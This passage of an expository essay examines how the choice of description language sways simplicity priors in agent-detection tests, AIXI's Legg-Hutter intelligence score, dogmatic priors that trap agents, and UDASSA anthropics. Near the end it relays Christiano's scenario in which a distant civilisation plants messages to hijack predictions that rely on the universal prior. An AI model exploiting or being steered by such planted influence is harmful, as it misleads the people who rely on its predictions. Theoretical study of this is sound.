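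Similarly, Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that isn't on the list of goals, which contains only balloons. The device class has gaps too, since its rules can't use the triangle's position on the grid.

When a system is described as an agent, the procedure for pursuing goals adds no bits to the description. An informal example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only the short sentence "it wants to win at Go." But that sentence predicts moves only when combined with a planner, so a language that counted the planner's bits would reduce the agent description's advantage.

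The relative prior weight of agents and devices is also a choice. Orseau and colleagues consider using the speed prior, which penalises long computations, for devices. This would penalise devices but not agents for time spent planning, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by lowering each goal's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This seems reasonable, but the factor of 2 is chosen to give sensible verdicts rather than derived from a theory of simplicity.

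### The price of a biased prior

Bayes' rule separates these choices from the evidence:

log₂ (odds of agent to device) = log₂ [P(agent) / P(device)] + log₂ (M_g / M_d)

The weights inside each class are part of M_g and M_d. If a single goal u and a single device d account for nearly all the probability of their classes, the last term becomes

(ℓ_d − ℓ_u) + Σ log₂ [π_u(action) / d(action)], summed over the observed actions.

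The log odds that a system is an agent rather than a device start at a fixed value, set by the prior between the two classes and the difference in code length. A bias of k bits towards devices means that this value is −k. Only the summed log-likelihood ratios of the observations grow as more observations are made.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use an example that makes the delay easy to calculate. In each trial, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes to it 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese and succeeds at that rate, and the device hypothesis is that it turns at random. Each success adds log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, and each failure subtracts 1.32 bits. The average gain is

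0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits per trial.

Each bit of bias therefore delays the verdict by about 3.6 trials. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "agent" takes about 36 trials without bias and about 396 with 100 bits of bias. If the mouse never missed and the agent hypothesis predicted this, each trial would add one bit of evidence, and the same 100-bit bias would delay the verdict by exactly 100 trials.

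Enough observations usually overcome the bias introduced by the choice of description language. If the agent hypothesis is true and the device hypothesis keeps giving noticeably different probabilities, the evidence for the agent hypothesis grows on average with each step, and the total eventually exceeds any fixed bias k.

### Reflexes that match the plan

Now suppose the device hypothesis is a reflex that turns towards the smell of cheese but gets it wrong one time in five. It gives every action the same probability as the agent hypothesis does. Each trial therefore adds log₂ 1 = 0 bits of evidence, and 100 bits of bias remain after a million trials.

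A thermostat can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally long, which is why Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put thermostats on the borderline. A language that shortens the device description by ten bits favors it by about 1,000 to 1, and observing the boiler won't change those odds.

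For the mouse, an experimenter could block the direct route to the cheese. The reflex would send the mouse into the barrier, and a planner would take the detour. But a device rule can include the detour too, and in a universal language it can include planning itself. Suppose c bits are enough for a program that takes any goal, plans for it in the given environment and outputs the resulting actions. Every agent with an ℓ_u-bit goal then has an exact copy among the devices, at most ℓ_u + c bits long. Adding up the copies gives

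M_d ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g,

so the evidence for "agent" can never exceed c bits. Orseau and colleagues mention this interpreter when they discuss the universal prior. If c is 2,000, the limit hardly matters. In a language with planning as a built-in instruction, c might be 5, and then even the most purposeful behaviour couldn't raise even odds above 32 to 1. If the prior between the classes favours devices by more than c bits, the odds favour "device" for ever.

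Any device's behaviour could also be that of an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. For example, the system may believe that it will lose all chance of success if it ever departs from that policy. They call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to tests like the one with the balloons. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), goes further and questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

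The theorem doesn't refute a test that uses weights, because a goal tailored to a complicated policy usually has a long description and so a low weight. But it does show that only the weights, or some other restriction on goals, can distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank one attribution of beliefs above another, and suspect that the solution depends on the limited resources of real agents.

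### Choosing variables instead of a language

MacDermott and colleagues don't use code lengths. They measure how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the result is 0.19 in natural units, which equals the 0.28 bits per trial calculated above.

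Any such measure has to exclude goals like "do exactly what I do". This one lets the researcher choose which variables a goal may mention, for example the cheese but not the mouse's own movements. The paper notes that the score depends heavily on this choice. If a goal may mention the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. If the researcher leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the number of values an outcome is divided into. The measure therefore still depends on what descriptions can mention, although it no longer depends on their length.

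Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can call a system an agent without first deciding where the system ends, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, unless some outside principle excludes it. They list Occam's razor as one such principle. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

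Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their objections is that in a grid without cheese, wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. This is not much of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure gives every behaviour there a score of zero, as it should if the score measures evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later. If every trial so far used cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" predict the same choices, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to whichever is shorter in the description language.

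In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people who interpret the same woman differently. Both predict her behavior well over the years, but they disagree about some crucial cases. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs, though each can still check how often their own predictions come true.

### Predicting a system and helping it

Armstrong distinguishes between treating something as an agent to predict what it will do, as Dennett does, and treating a person as an agent to find out what they prefer in order to help them. For prediction, any accurate account is good enough, including the one in which Anna is perfectly rational.

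People easily overlook the difference between inferring what someone wants and predicting what they will do because, in Armstrong's view, human goals and the human ability to predict other people evolved together. Empathy therefore helps with both tasks, and correctly guessing a neighbour's wishes usually helps predict what the neighbour will do next. A machine without empathy can be good at one task and bad at the other.

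The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's movements equally well. They point out that adding a minus sign for the first mouse would separate the two. But the sign would record only which way the mouse runs, so it couldn't show that the mouse likes cheese, just as Anna's running couldn't show that she likes to run.

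## Measuring intelligence with the universal prior

An observer couldn't tell from the movements of a mouse whether it liked cheese or hated it. Someone measuring intelligence can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which outcomes earn points, then counting how many the mouse collects. But a mouse that does well in one maze may do badly in another, so a general score has to average over many tasks. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging over every task that a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. The weight of each task therefore depends on the description language used to measure simplicity.

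### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent picks one of a finite set of actions, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a program that gives the probability of each response, given everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy π in ν is its expected average reward:

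V_ν^π = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The discount weights γ_t, which have a finite sum, set how much each step counts. A policy that gets full reward at every step has a value of 1.

Each environment has a prior weight w_ν, usually 2^(−K(ν)). Legg–Hutter intelligence is the weighted sum of a policy's values:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν^π, summed over all computable environments ν

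AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, treats the same weights as probabilities. It updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes it as the Bayes-optimal agent "with respect to the prior". Maximising expected reward under the weights w is the same as maximising Υ, so AIXI has the highest possible score as long as the agent and the scale use the same reference machine. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists still use it as a standard. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal measure of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper limit.

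The weights apply to environments, so the length of a policy's description doesn't affect its score. A person whose brain takes 10^15 bits to describe gets the same score as a ten-line program that behaves the same way. The choice of description language can lower a human's score only by giving more weight to environments in which humans do badly.

Suppose there are two buttons. Environment L pays 1 whenever the agent presses the left button, and environment R pays 1 whenever it presses the right one. The first step carries a tenth of the total discount weight. One language gives L a one-bit program and R a two-bit program, and another does the reverse. Leaving out all other environments, the scores are:

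| Policy | L weighs 1/2, R weighs 1/4 | L weighs 1/4, R weighs 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Start left, and switch if unpaid | 0.725 | 0.7 |

Changing the language reverses the ranking of the two policies that don't learn but hardly affects the one that does, because a wrong first press loses it only one step of reward. In other environments, the same mistake loses all the reward.

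The choice of language can also affect which environments matter at all to an agent's intelligence score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in the simpler ones. Changing the language can move an environment from one group to the other.

### Scrambled actions

Leike and Hutter built two reference machines that make AIXI behave badly. The first works on an agent with a lifetime of m steps, meaning the discount weights are zero after step m.

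The two actions are 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine starts with a key of m bits, followed by an ordinary program for an environment. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit of the key is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With the key 011, for example, the actions 0, 1, 1 reach the environment as 0, 0, 0.

All keys have the same length, so the prior makes them equally likely. The scrambled actions are therefore equally likely to be any of the 2^m possible sequences, whatever the agent does. The agent may work out from a response how the machine treated its last action, but it can't use this to predict the next bit of the key. Every policy has the same expected reward, so all are optimal. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior.

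This machine has to be built for a particular lifetime of m steps. If the agent lives longer, the scrambling stops and its choices matter again.

### A punishment that the agent never tests

The second machine also works for agents with unlimited lifetimes. Let π be any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and let ξ be the mixture of all environments weighted by an ordinary universal prior. A new environment, ν, responds exactly as ξ does as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives zero reward forever.

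The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.001, an agent using this prior starts out about 99.9 per cent sure that leaving π will end all reward.

Following π gives the agent no evidence about which hypothesis is true, because under π both give every response the same probability. The odds are therefore still about 1,000 to 1 after a million steps. In the last section, the reflex that turned towards the smell of cheese matched the planning mouse in the same way. Here, a single action that departs from π could distinguish the hypotheses, but the agent expects to lose nearly everything by taking it.

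If the agent leaves π, it can get reward only if ν is false, so its expected reward from leaving is at most 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected reward from following π is more than that. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If π predicts one bit in three correctly, AIXI with this prior will also get only one in three right forever, although tossing a coin would get half right.

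The dogmatic prior is still a problem for the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops AIXI-like agents that are part of the world they predict, cites it as a case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

### Rigging the scale

So far the agent has had the bad prior. We can also leave AIXI alone and change the prior that defines the score.

AIXI is computing its first move on an ordinary machine, and suppose that move is to press the left button. In environment ν, pressing left first leads to reward 0 for ever, and pressing right first leads to reward 1 for ever. The new scale gives ν a weight of 0.999 and shares the remaining 0.001 among all environments in their old proportions. Then

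Υ(AIXI) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × AIXI's old score ≤ 0.001.

By Leike and Hutter's Corollary 14, any policy that starts by pressing right scores at least 0.999, even if it acts foolishly afterwards. On this scale, no policy that makes a definite first choice can score between 0.001 and 0.999. An AIXI that used the new weights would press right.

Conversely, Corollary 15 shows that any computable policy, even "do nothing", is nearly the most intelligent one in some language. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so a policy's first k steps determine nearly all of its value if k is large enough. For any computable policy π, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow π for those k steps. AIXI with this prior has the highest intelligence score under that prior, so π must score almost as high.

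An agent's score can be close to the maximum achievable and still be low, if no agent can score high. But such a score can also be high in absolute terms. For example, if an environment with weight 0.999 gives a reward of 1 until the agent does something, and 0 from then on, an agent that does nothing scores at least 0.999.

The same is true of human policies. For example, a person might type in an environment that gives no reward for the first hundred keystrokes, then tests whether the typing is human-like. Anyone who passes gets full reward forever, and anyone who fails gets none. If those hundred keystrokes carry one per cent of the discount weight and the environment has a prior weight of 0.999, a person who always passes scores at least 0.989. If the environment instead rewards only those who fail, the same person, typing the same words, scores at most 0.001.

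The machine V, described earlier, used such a test to make human transcripts improbable. The scale here changes the reward for typing like a human, but not the probability of a transcript. We can't learn anything about what the person can do from either number.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Bad priors do lasting harm to agents because agents see only the results of the actions they take. A diner who always orders the soup, for example, never finds out what the fish was like. Forecasters don't have this problem, since they find out whether it rained no matter what they predicted.

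*Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that switching machines changes a string's prior probability by at most a fixed factor. As the opening section showed, this limits the extra prediction errors over all time. The limit is always finite, but a poor enough choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large, as Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

Changing the reference machine can't lower a policy's intelligence score by more than a fixed factor, but this guarantees very little. If ten extra bits are enough to run the old machine's programs on the new one, no environment's weight falls by more than a factor of 2^10, so no policy's score does either. A score of 0.9 could still fall to about 0.0009. For a predictor, a fixed amount of extra error becomes negligible on average over endless predictions, but an agent may lose all its future reward in one step.

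AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value, but its estimates for other policies, including better ones, can remain wrong forever.

Putting existing knowledge before new data, as Rathmanner and Hutter recommend for prediction, doesn't remove this difficulty. A long record rules out environments that disagree with it, but an environment can match the whole record and still penalize the next action if nobody has tried it before.

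Even an ordinary machine doesn't guarantee enough exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains a result by Laurent Orseau about an agent that can get a reward of 1/2 at every step from a familiar action, or spend many steps without reward checking an alternative. Whatever its universal prior, AIXI eventually decides the familiar action is good enough and stops checking. If the alternative later starts to give a reward of 1, AIXI never detects the change and gets 1/2 less than it could at every step from then on.

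### What the rigged machines cost

Leike and Hutter also give upper limits on the length of the translators between their two machines and an ordinary machine U:

| Prior | To run the rigged machine on U | To run U on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m bits |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε bits, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. The other terms describe the lifetime m, the policy π and the number ε. These terms can all be small, since a lifetime of a million, the policy "do nothing" and an ε of 0.001 have short descriptions.

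The two machines differ in the second column. For an agent that lives a million steps, the indifference prior needs a translator of up to a million bits, because every program must include a key. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.001 needs only ten. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, yet these ten are enough to determine everything an agent does while it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. A rule that admits machines with short translators would need a very low limit on their length to exclude the dogmatic machine.

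*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third case, in which the second translator has length zero. The case concerns AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that follows only policies it can prove never overestimate their own reward. The rigged machine does exactly what U does, but at each step it also spends some time looking for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high reward estimate if it found one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so every object has the same complexity on both machines. But on the rigged machine AIXItl cannot approve any policy, because its proof system cannot prove its own consistency.

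### Exploring, and what it costs

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, doesn't regard any of this as a defect. In *responses to all criticisms of aixi* (2025), Wyeth argues that a choice of machine encodes some knowledge and that not exploring is reasonable when exploring is too risky under the prior. Somebody can correct the agent's errors by giving it a record of what other actions led to. This is a fair defence of AIXI as an agent with people around to teach it, since a record of one harmless departure from π would refute the dogmatic environment. The defence doesn't help the score Υ, because its weights are fixed before anyone sees any data.

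Another remedy is to make the agent explore whether or not exploring is optimal under its prior. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, acts like AIXI but explores for a while whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. As long as it doesn't become far-sighted too quickly, its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves the stronger result that the shortfall itself, not just its average, goes to zero for Inq, an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead.

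These guarantees concern the distant future, and an agent can lose a lot of reward before then. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares AIXI-style planning with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. For example, an agent might face 101 levers, where the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that always pulls the first lever earns one point less than an agent that always pulls the best one. Thompson sampling earns about 50 points less, because it tries about half the levers before finding the best one.

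Exploration can also destroy an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to get almost full reward for ever, such an agent must keep trying everything, so with probability 1 it eventually either destroys itself or loses any further opportunity to do so. Cohen et al. count the second outcome as incapacity, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

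The definition of optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap doesn't fail by this definition, because no policy could do better from there. An exploring agent can therefore escape its prior's bias and still end up with almost no reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The approach relies on a mentor who already knows what is dangerous instead of on a good prior.

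### Worlds without traps and symmetric scales

The two-button example suggests a different restriction. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can always recover from a mistake. If the prior covers only ergodic environments with finitely many states, and the agent looks further ahead as it ages, AIXI-style planning converges to optimal behaviour. The thesis stresses that both conditions are necessary. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring, because the time lost to exploration never becomes negligible. Cohen and colleagues object that the real world isn't ergodic, and that methods designed for worlds without danger may fail catastrophically in it.

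We could also drop the weights on environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without weights, one policy could still count as better than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is better than any other in this sense. Once two policies choose different actions, some environment gives the first full reward forever and the second none, and another environment does the opposite.

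Symmetry is a milder requirement. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1 and gives every environment a twin that swaps rewards and punishments. Requiring each program to start with a bit that selects which version to run makes any ordinary machine symmetric, so an environment and its twin have equal weights. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so its gains and losses cancel. Its score is exactly 0, so an agent that does nothing can no longer rank near the top.

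Even on a symmetric machine, the score of a policy that responds to rewards still depends on the language. Suppose two environments share nearly all the weight. One starts with a reward of 0.1, then pays 0.9 if the agent presses left and −0.9 if it presses right. The other starts with −0.1, then pays −0.9 for left and 0.9 for right. An agent that presses left after a reward and right after a punishment scores about 0.9, and one that does the opposite scores about −0.9. Swapping the buttons in both environments keeps the machine symmetric but swaps the two agents' scores. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a candidate for a desirable property of a machine, but acknowledges that such properties are elusive.

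Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine may be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-related environments have short programs would give a measure of intelligence at chess. On this view, the keyboard scales above measure how well somebody imitates a human typist, or avoids resembling one. Each score is then meaningful, but can no longer be claimed to measure intelligence in general.

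Legg and Joel Veness tested the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They drew random programs from a very simple programming language, ran several learning agents on them and averaged the rewards. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language made no qualitative difference. Because this was the only reference machine they had tried, they had some hope that there was nothing special about it. This is good evidence that a simple language needn't produce absurd rankings. But they judged the language by whether its ranking matched what they already believed about the agents, and there is no agreed ranking to check against for a mind whose abilities are in dispute.

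## The probability of being a particular observer

Some environments in the Legg–Hutter score simulate a world with many inhabitants. The program for such an environment must specify both the world's laws and which inhabitant is the agent. A simplicity prior over environments therefore includes a prior over who the agent is.

The same prior might also give the probability of being one observer rather than another. Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a sleeping woman. Both women wake in identical rooms with identical memories, and each wonders which of the two she is. Each would naturally give the two possibilities a probability of one half. With infinitely many copies, equal probabilities are impossible, because they would add up to more than one if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero. Dai (1999), in *reasoning under computational limitations*, therefore calls it logically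 inconsistent to think oneself equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. Bostrom (1999), replying in the same exchange, quotes the only solution Dai could see, which is to assume that one is more likely to be near the centre.

### From universes to observer-moments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already worked out a more general version of this idea on a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist. In *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998), he compares ways of weighting "observer-instants", each of which is a mind at one moment, written as a string of bits. The first gives every observer-instant the full prior weight of its world. Dai rejects this because simple worlds that only count contain vast numbers of observer-instants and would get nearly all the weight. The second divides each world's weight equally among its observer-instants, which works only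 if their number is finite. The third ignores worlds and gives each observer-instant the universal prior of its own string. This doesn't require counting observer-instants, and Dai notes that it is less sensitive to what counts as an observer.

The third way became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is another name for the universal prior. An observer-moment is a slice of conscious experience too short to contain any noticeable change. *Summary of UDASSA*, by the cryptographer Hal Finney, describes the self-selection assumption as the view that each of us should treat our present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal prior. An observer-moment recorded by the string x therefore has a weight of roughly 2^(−K(x)).

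Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, describes Dai's method for estimating this weight. One program, n bits long, generates a universe. A second program, m bits long, takes that universe as its input and prints the observer-moment. Together they contribute

2^(−(n + m)).

The program that counts up in binary has a tiny n but contributes almost nothing, because m is about as long as the record. For a universe like ours, Finney estimates that m could be under 1,000 bits, including about 300 for the brain's location, whereas the observer-moment would fill gigabytes.

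Finney had earlier used description length to answer a puzzle about what makes a physical system a mind. Someone could find Albert Einstein's mind in a sofa by using an elaborate enough scheme for matching physical events to thoughts. In *Computability of consciousness* (1999), Finney argues that this scheme is far longer than the one for Einstein's brain, but admits that somebody could design a "measuring engine" on which the sofa's scheme is the short one. He hoped that Dai's method would go wrong only in a vanishingly small set of worlds. But the measuring engine is a reference machine like any other, and anyone who adopts it will find Einstein in the sofa wherever that sofa exists.

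In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes the same theory and credits Dai with the original version. He applies the prior directly to experiences, and argues that the shortest description of his own experiences specifies a simple universe and the location of his brain within it. When Dai asked which universal machine he would use, Christiano replied that he had no idea how to choose one.

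### World and claw

In his 2021 examination of UDASSA, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the part of a program that generates a universe the *world* and the part that extracts one observer's data the *claw*, like the claw in an arcade machine.

Carlsmith separates two assumptions behind this picture. The work-tape assumption is that when the reference machine runs the shortest programs for somebody's experience, it simulates a world in its working memory and then copies data from one inhabitant. The input-tape assumption is that those programs have one stretch of bits for the world and a separate stretch for the claw. Comparing two inhabitants by the lengths of their claws alone requires the input-tape assumption, because the world takes the same number of bits for both only under that assumption.

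The work-tape assumption is plausible because physics compresses so much of what people see. But Finney only strongly suspects that something like it is true, and there are many other ways to compress data. A commenter on Christiano's essay asks whether the thoughts of Socrates contain all of general relativity and quantum mechanics. A smaller, cruder world might generate those thoughts with fewer bits.

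On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, the claw must also locate the right branch, and Finney feared that this would take more bits than writing out the observer-moment directly. His estimate is probably too pessimistic. Most branchings leave no trace in a given brain, so a huge number of branches contain the same observer-moment, and their contributions to its probability add up. The claw then has to specify only the outcomes that did shape the brain, which a direct description must also include.

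Even if the machine simulates a world and extracts data from it, the shortest program may not do these separately. Carlsmith suggests that the claw, the part that extracts the data, could reuse the bits that encode physics as a set of coordinates. Suppose specifying an ordinary location takes 300 bits, but the instruction "go to the place given by the first 300 bits of this program" takes only 20. An observer at that place then gets 2^280 times the weight of an ordinary inhabitant. Writing the same physics in another language changes the program's first 300 bits, so they point to a different place and a different observer gets the extra weight.

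### Two rooms and two coordinate systems

A much smaller example shows how the language affects the odds even when both assumptions hold. The two women from the copying machine are now in rooms along a corridor 5,700 metres long. Room A is 700 metres from the west end, and room B is 700 metres from the east end, or 5,000 metres from the west end. The claw is the instruction "extract what the person at this distance sees", followed by the distance from the west end in binary. The number 700 has 10 binary digits and 5,000 has 13. The world, the rest of the claw and a fixed-length label giving the number of digits to read each add the same number of bits to both programs, so the programs differ in length by only 3 bits.

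| Where the language measures from | Room A | Room B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| West end | 700 m, 10 bits | 5,000 m, 13 bits | 8 to 1 |
| East end | 5,000 m, 13 bits | 700 m, 10 bits | 1 to 8 |

Each woman should be 8/9 sure that she is in room A if we use the first language, and 8/9 sure that she is in room B if we use the second. The women, their rooms and the laws of their world are the same in both cases. Until one of them opens her door, they see the same things, so no evidence can favour one set of odds over the other.

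The odds would still be limited in a longer corridor. If the instruction "measure from the other end" takes 20 bits, the description of a room close to either end is at most 20 bits longer than it would be in the language that favours that room. The actual universe, though, has far more than two places a language could measure from.

Carlsmith tests odds like these with bets. Suppose each woman can stake £4 to win £1 if she turns out to be in room A. With the western language, each expects to gain 8/9 × £1 − 1/9 × £4, or about 44 pence, so both accept. The woman in room A wins £1 and the woman in room B loses £4, so together they lose £3 every time the experiment is run. Carlsmith objects that the woman in room B is just as real as the woman in room A, and that nobody leaving such a room should expect to find that it was room A eight times out of nine.

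### Infinite hotels and divided computers

Supporters accept unequal odds partly because they make infinite populations manageable. Imagine a hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms and an identical guest in each. A simple prefix-free code writes a room number with d binary digits after d − 1 zeros, which tell the machine how many digits to read. The address is then 2d − 1 bits long. There are 2^(d−1) rooms with d-digit numbers, so together they have a weight of

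2^(d−1) × 2^(−(2d−1)) = 2^(−d).

Room 1 therefore gets half the total weight, rooms 2 and 3 share a quarter, rooms 4 to 7 share an eighth, and so on. The rooms numbered above 1,048,575 together get about one millionth.

This also limits how much the size of a population can influence beliefs about the universe. Some theories of self-location give a universe weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who might be us. On these theories, a guest with no evidence about the hotel's size should be certain that it is infinite. With the code above, the infinite hotel gets only twice as much weight as a hotel with a single room, and only about one millionth more than a hotel with 1,048,575 rooms.

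The drawback is that a guest in the infinite hotel should be 50 per cent sure of being in room 1. Carlsmith argues that supporters can't soften this result without losing some of what they gained, and the trade-off can be calculated for the hotel. If the same code applies to every hotel and room 1 has a share s of the infinite hotel's weight, the infinite hotel has 1/s times the weight of the single-room one. A code that treats the first million rooms almost equally makes s about one millionth, so the infinite hotel has about a million times the weight of the single-room one. Carlsmith grants that any set of ordinary probabilities over infinitely many guests has to favour some of them. His objection is stronger for two women in a corridor, because they can be given equal probabilities.

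Boltzmann brains raise a version of the infinite hotel problem in cosmology. These are brains that form by accident from randomly moving particles, perhaps long after the last stars have died. If the universe lasts forever, infinitely many of them might have exactly the experience of someone now alive. If every observer with that experience counted equally, that person would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. Supporters of UDASSA reply that a brain in such a vast stretch of random motion has an extremely long address. But a claw can avoid using that address by finding the living person first and then searching for the earliest later copy. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has only about a millionth of the living person's weight. However, the number of bits depends on the reference machine, and a machine with the search built in might need only one.

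The other advantage is that the theory handles cases where the number of observers is unclear. Christiano imagines a simulated person running on a computer two atoms thick. The computer is then split into two, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If the number of people matters, it must double at some instant during the split, but there seems to be no reason to pick one instant over another. On Christiano's theory, the split changes nothing important because the total weight stays the same. There are now two simulations to point to, but pointing to either one takes an extra bit, so each has half the original weight.

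Carlsmith replies that this result depends on a claw that selects atoms or points in space. If the claw selects computers or patterns of cause and effect instead, thickness might not matter at all. He adds that if thickness does matter, a simulated person should pay a lot to move to a thicker computer, even though they would feel no difference.

### People who are easy to find

Finney noticed that his method favours large, slow minds because they are easier to locate. If a claw works by giving coordinates in space and time, locating a mind takes one bit less if it fills twice the volume or if its thoughts last twice as long. Moving a person into a computer a million times smaller and a million times faster would add about 40 bits to the coordinates and divide the person's weight by about a trillion. Finney tentatively accepted this result and compared such a move to taking a large chance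 of dying.

Landmarks have the same effect. Someone standing beside a black hole or an enormous sign may have a shorter address than someone a mile away. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* points out that a person's weight would change during a walk in the park, as their distance from the origin of the coordinates changed, although they wouldn't feel any more or less real.

Christiano has argued that inhabitants of simple universes might make themselves easy to find. A universe with short laws could contain a civilisation that lasts for an immense time, works out that beings elsewhere make predictions with the universal prior, and wants to influence them. Its members could copy out the data that such a predictor has already seen, add a continuation of their own choosing, and put this message where a short claw would pick it up. Two programs would then fit the predictor's data, one that reads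 the predictor's own camera and one that reads the message. In Christiano's illustration, the claw for the camera takes 1,000 bits and the claw for the message 600, so if the two worlds take about the same number of bits to describe, the message gets nearly all the weight. Both claw lengths are guesses, and a different reference machine could reverse them. The civilisation's share therefore depends on how well its members guess which machine the predictor uses and how that machine turns a simulated world into output. The main objection is that nothing they can observe depends on the output rule, so they have no evidence that a monument conspicuous to them would be easy for the machine to locate, and effort and intelligence can't improve their guess. Christiano answers that they can write the message in many places at once, and need only do better than a camera that nobody positioned with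 the machine in mind.

### Nobody knows the shortest claw

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify the claws that matter. He imagines ten identical people in a row of rooms labelled with prime numbers from left to right. Their hats get larger from right to left, and pigeons on every second hat sing progressively less popular songs. The shortest claw might use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of, and each choice favours a different person.

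Someone who doesn't know which claw is shortest could reasonably give each of the ten people a probability of one tenth. This assignment comes from ignorance about the claws and would be just as reasonable without UDASSA. It also doesn't help us compare worlds with different numbers of people. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. A researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of waking, and wakes her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give heads?

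Rice shows that the answer depends on the format of the address:

- If all three possible wakings have addresses of the same length, each gets a third of the weight, and heads has a probability of 1/3.
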